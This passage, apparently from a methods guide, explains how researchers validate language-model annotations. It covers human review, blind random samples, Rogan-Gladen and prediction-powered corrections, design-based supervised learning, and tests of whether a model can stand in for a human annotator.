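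Yi's method shows reviewers two conflicting versions, so they get help from the models but have no single suggestion to approve. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring, which is plausible, though the study doesn't compare it with showing one version or none. Both versions can still be wrong, as with "Taibout", where the reviewer picked one of two wrong versions.

A reviewer who sees two differing versions also knows that at least one model has made a mistake. Reviewers tend to overlook rare errors, and showing both versions may help because every item they see contains an error.

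### Experts who record terrorist attacks

Some experts change their answers only a little when they see suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff read news reports and record details of each attack. The study compared experts working alone, experts who could see a model's suggestions, and the model alone. The experts recorded nine details, such as the country and the number of people killed, for 212 groups of reports.

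The experts spent 25% less time when they saw the model's suggestions, and they used about 60% of them. They accepted 92% of the suggestions for country but only 40% for location. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the definitions. "Country" is clear, but "location" could mean a region, a town or a particular building. A more precise instruction might therefore prevent many of the overturns.

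When the experts worked without suggestions, their answers still matched the model's more than 55% of the time. When they could see the suggestions, they used a similar share, 60%, so they would probably have written many of the accepted answers anyway. The comparison is rough because the experts chose which suggestions to use, while a program determined whether their unaided answers matched the model's.

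The model was much less reliable on its own. When the reports left out a detail such as the number of people killed, the correct answer was "not available". Most of the models tested gave that answer in only about a quarter of these cases and usually invented one in the rest. An invented number can look as plausible as a real one, so a reviewer has to check any number against the source before accepting it.

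The experts also had to decide which reports described the same attack. They sorted 500 documents into 371 groups, and the best automatic method reproduced 203 of those groups exactly. Reviewers who checked only the details would miss grouping mistakes, such as deaths from two attacks recorded under one.

### Using a model to check people

Routing can also help researchers decide whose work to reread. *Auto-Features* first tested whether Gemini was reliable enough for this. Gemini repeated 1,301 of the human annotators' tasks, using the same lists of possible features. Kappa was 0.68 between Gemini and people, and 0.64 between two people. Only 108 tasks had answers from more than one person, so the paper concludes only that Gemini was as reliable as an additional annotator.

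The team then scored 44 annotator accounts against the model. Low scores led them to the two cases of misunderstanding described in the previous section, but a low score could also mean that an annotator had received harder items or was right when the model was wrong.

Comparing annotators on similar items would make their scores fairer, because harder items could affect them greatly. The model gave exactly the same answer as people 82% of the time when they had linked a phrase to no feature, but only 14% of the time when they had chosen four or more. Many of the mismatches in the second group were human mistakes, but a longer list of features also gives two careful annotators more chances to differ.

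Explanations can help separate mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. In VariErr, an earlier method, several people label a text and explain their choices, then judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid. A label whose explanation is judged invalid may be an error, while two different labels with valid explanations may both be acceptable. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng) uses language models to write and check the explanations instead. That should be cheaper, but a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong label, so people still need to check some of the labels the models accept.

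## What a blind random sample adds

A few hundred blind labels on randomly chosen items are enough to estimate how far off the model's totals are, and in which direction. Pangakis and colleagues recommend labeling 250 to 1,250 texts, or more when a category is very rare. Many researchers skip this step. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to annotate social science data, and 48 of the 85 papers that recommended the practice ignored validation.

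### Correcting a total with known error rates

Suppose a model compares 5,000 pairs of survey answers and labels 60% of them equivalent. The true share may differ because the model makes errors. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. The correction needs two figures from the blind sample: sensitivity (Se), which is another name for recall, and specificity (Sp), which is the share of truly different pairs that the model labels different.

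*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for a model judge. If θ is the true share of equivalent pairs, the share that the model labels equivalent, *p*, combines correct and false matches:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected share is 0.50 / 0.85, or 58.8%, which is 2,941 pairs. The model finds 2,794 of them and wrongly adds 206 others, for a total of 3,000.

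The correction is small because the 147 equivalent pairs the model missed cancel most of the 206 it wrongly marked as equivalent. If only 10% of pairs were equivalent, the errors would cancel less, and the same model would mark 18.5% as equivalent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, shows errors cancelling in real data. In a check of 200 add-ons, its detector missed 11 of the 63 flawed ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Correcting for these errors moved the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

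The correction works badly for rare labels. If the model's share of positive labels is lower than its false-positive rate, the corrected share is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to compare 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. In a calibration set, the model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. To avoid negative shares, the study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the model marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.

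Three errors are a weak basis for that threshold, because the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%. If the model marked 5% of pairs as similar, the true share could be from zero to about 4.5%. The study includes this uncertainty in its intervals, and it resamples whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent.

No correction is possible if the model never uses a label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked AI agents' handling of transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. Multiplying or shifting that zero can't reveal how many failures the model missed. A milder problem arises when a model is barely better than guessing. Se + Sp − 1 is then small, which makes the correction unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If it is 0.2, for example, the correction multiplies any sampling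 error in *p* by five.

The correction can also mislead when error rates differ between groups. In the invented survey about moving house, 20% of both younger and older people mentioned family, but the model's labels gave 21.6% for younger people and 29.6% for older people. The model found every true mention, and its specificity was 98% for younger people, 88% for older people and 93% overall. Correcting with the overall specificity gives the right total for the whole survey, 20%, but it gives 15.7% for younger people and 24.3% for older people, so the false difference grows from 8 points to 8.6. Correcting with each group's own specificity gives 20% for both.

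### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler method skips the error rates and measures the bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the model's average over all items and add the average human-minus-model difference in the blind sample:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

Here *f* is the model's label and *Y* is the human's, each 1 for equivalent and 0 for different. The first sum covers all *N* items and the second covers the *n* items in the sample. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator.

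Suppose people label 300 of the 5,000 pairs blind. In 12 pairs (4%) only the model's label is "equivalent", and in 3 pairs (1%) only the human's is. The average difference, human minus model, is 1% − 4%, or −3 points, so the estimate is 60% − 3 points, or 57%.

The 95% margin of error depends on how much the differences vary:

1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N)

The differences have a variance (σ²_d) of 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491, and the model's labels have a variance (σ²_f) of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The margin is therefore 2.9 percentage points. If the researcher used only the 300 human labels, the margin would be 5.6 points. It would take about 1,160 human labels to match the smaller margin without the model.

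| Blind labels | Margin from human labels alone | Margin with the model's labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 300 | 5.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the texts. The table shows why the number of labels is a better guide than the percentage, since 5% is only 50 labels in a survey of 1,000 replies but 5,000 in a collection of 100,000.

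Adding the model's labels can make the estimate less precise. In the burning house survey with few pets, two annotators each labeled 4.5% of answers "pet" and agreed on 95% of all answers. Suppose one of the two is a model, and it labels 5,000 answers like these. With 300 blind human labels, the margin of error is 2.3 points from the human labels alone and 2.6 points with the model's labels added. The margin grows because the two annotators disagree on 5% of answers, which is more than the 4.5% that each labels "pet".

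A refinement called PPI++ solves this problem by giving the model's labels less weight:

θ̂ = human average in the sample + λ × (model's average over all items − model's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives essentially the original method. For the pet survey, the best value is about 0.4, which lowers the margin to 2.1 points.

The blind labels must come from a random sample of the items the researcher wants to count. The model's labels must also be independent of that sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. Pew revised its prompt until the model matched a set of human codes. Using those same codes to calculate the correction would break this rule and make the correction too small.

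Hiding the model's labels is just as important. Suppose the people labelling the 300 pairs can see the model's labels and don't record half of their disagreements. Only the model then applies the label to 2% of pairs, and only the human to 0.5%, which gives an estimate of 58.5%, plus or minus 2.2 points. Anchoring pulls the estimate towards the model's 60% and makes it look more precise.

The correction can't be carried over to another survey because its size depends on the true share of equivalent pairs. A model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 overstates that share by 1.2 points when it is 58.8%, but by 8.5 points when it is 10%. The Rogan-Gladen error rates can in principle be reused if the model makes each kind of error as often on the new answers as it did on the old ones.

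### From totals to regressions

Many researchers use regression to estimate how a label relates to something else, such as age or party. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated this with uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their solution, design-based supervised learning, applies the same kind of correction to each text before running the regression. A program first predicts the human label from the model's label and other information about the text. The researcher then replaces each label with a corrected value:

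Ỹ = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

Here *g* is the prediction and *Y* is the human label. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's chance of being chosen for human labelling.

Suppose people label a random tenth of the texts, so π is 0.1, and *g* is simply the model's label. An unchecked text that the model labelled 1 keeps the value 1. If a person checks such a text and decides it should be 0, its value becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. The correction is this large because each error found in a one-in-ten sample stands for about nine others that nobody checked. Those nine errors add 9 to the total, and the −9 cancels them.

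The researcher then runs the regression on these values. If the model makes more errors on older people's replies, the corrections fall mainly on those replies, which on average removes the false difference between the groups. The program divides the texts into several parts and predicts the labels in each part using human labels from the others, so a text's own human label never influences its prediction.

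The method works even if the model's labels are badly biased, as long as researchers know each text's probability of being checked, π, and π is never zero. They can check a larger share of texts from a rare category, because dividing by π corrects for the uneven sampling. But if they send people only low-confidence labels, every high-confidence text has a π of zero, and no formula can estimate the errors there.

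*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can get more precise results by keeping the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points readers to two free software packages, ppi_py and dsl, that do the calculations.

Sometimes a researcher uses the label to explain an outcome, as when asking whether people who mention a pet are happier. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends that the people checking such labels also shouldn't see the outcome, since knowing that someone is happy might affect how they read an ambiguous answer. It also recommends that they check texts in which the model didn't find the theme. In the paper's own application, correcting the model's misses removed all of the bias. Correcting its false positives removed none, so reviewing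 only the positive labels would not have reduced the bias.

### False findings from uncorrected labels

Baumann and colleagues measured how often uncorrected labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing positions on economics than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels.

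GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and a significant difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the 26% with the combined 36% to get an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, close to the 53% they got by assigning labels at random.

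The study counts a mismatch even when the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, although the two estimates may be almost identical, so these figures don't mean that a third of published findings based on model labels are false. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred with much clearer results. The models are also old, and better models had lower risks, but high accuracy wasn't a reliable safeguard. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still carried a risk of 16%.

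The direction of the errors helps explain this. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators labelling the outcomes of a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0. One made random errors, which shrank the estimated effect to about 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but their errors were related to the treatment, and their labels gave more misleading results.

When Baumann and colleagues mixed a few human labels in with the model's, the false positive rate stayed at 30–38%, because replacing 100 labels out of 10,000 leaves 99% of the data unchanged. Using only the 100 human labels lowered the rate to around 10%. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also lowered it sharply, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

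With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%. In the example of the 5,000 pairs, adding the model's labels halved the margin of error, but that model disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, while the models in this study did poorly on many tasks. A researcher can use the same blind sample to calculate the margin of error with and without the model's labels and see which is smaller.

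Researchers can also reach false conclusions by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives an interesting result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before looking at the results, and reporting every combination tried.

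### Can the model replace an annotator?

A corrected total doesn't show whether the model's individual labels are as good as a person's. The benchmark for that is how often people agree with each other. If two careful people agree on 80% of items, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with either of them on 95%.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this benchmark into a formal test of whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does:

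1. At least three people and the model label the same random items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, counts how many of the others chose the model's label and how many chose that person's.
3. The researcher works out how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
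4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

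Suppose a model and an annotator called Rosa label 100 pairs. The model matches the other annotators better on 6 pairs, Rosa does on 10, and they tie on 84. Counting ties for both, the model scores 90% and Rosa 94%. If Rosa is an expert, the allowance is 20 points, so the model wins easily despite the 4-point gap. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points, and the model doesn't win because 100 pairs aren't enough to show that the true gap is smaller than that (p = 0.07). A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and a report should state which allowance the researcher used.

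On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed the test. But a common label can distort the result. Experts rated summaries of news articles for consistency on a five-point scale and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed, while stronger models that used more of the scale failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

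The test also depends on good annotators, since it uses their shared view as the best available guide to the truth. Weak annotators are easier to beat, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

Each annotator also has to label enough of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its version takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha many times on resampled data. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by less than a tenth. For example, if alpha is 0.80 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.78 after the replacement.

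With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used whichever prompt worked best, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90. Replacing one label in three there lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even random labels began to pass.

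Replacing one annotator with a model is also much safer than replacing all of them, because the remaining people can outvote the model's mistakes. In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), five people rated explanations of common-sense answers. Replacing one of them with GPT-4o mostly maintained or raised agreement. But GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the majority's, and two people plus a model reproduced the full group's ratings less well (0.83) than three people did (0.89).

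Baumann and colleagues found that models could pass the test and still produce false conclusions, because a model can match people as often as they match each other while making errors that favour one group.

### Comparing two kappas

More simply, researchers often compare the kappa between a model and a person with the kappa between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI models respond when users dispute their answers. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 responses in four ways. An expert labelled 320 of them, and a second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's.

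| Label | Kappa, model and first expert (320 responses) | Kappa, two experts (100 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Who the response treated as the authority | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How it handled the disagreement socially | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What support it gave | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Overall, the model agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did. On the hardest label, which records whether the response kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the model's and the second expert's kappas with the first expert were nearly equal. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that this label is hard largely because the distinctions between its categories are fine.

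Another figure in the paper shows why both kappas should come from the same items. The experts agreed on the outcome of the claim in 69 of the 100 shared responses, and the model chose their label in only 31 of those (44.9%). Even if the model had matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 69 for the second expert. This gap didn't show in the model's higher score on the full 320.

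The model did much better when Alnasser and colleagues merged the four outcomes into two, keeping the claim or giving it up. It then matched the experts on 85.2% of the responses where the experts agreed with each other. Its labels therefore support conclusions about whether models give up a claim, but are less reliable for measuring how far models soften one.

### When the human labels are wrong

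All these corrections estimate how people would have labelled the full set, and people's labels aren't always right. In the example of the 5,000 pairs, the correction lowered the share of equivalent pairs from 60% to 57%. Suppose the people missed one equivalent pair in 20 and never labelled a non-equivalent pair as equivalent. The true share would then be 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%, so the model's original figure was correct and the correction made it wrong.

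In the re-judging at TREC, an independent person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the trained assessors, which shows that the risk is real. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their study treats human labels as free of error. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed to make this assumption more plausible, but this also removed some of the hardest cases.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that corrects a regression by combining several imperfect sets of labels, from people, models or both, without assuming that any label is correct. The sets can differ in accuracy. But if every annotator makes the same mistake on the same items, their labels look the same as if everyone were right. Omar and colleagues call bias shared by people and models a limitation of every test based on human labels.

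Some questions may have no single correct label. Whether a comment is offensive can depend on who reads it, and a model that follows the majority can pass a replacement test while misrepresenting a minority. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. They also offer a stricter version, which a model fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's, because a study of how opinions differ needs to preserve disagreement.
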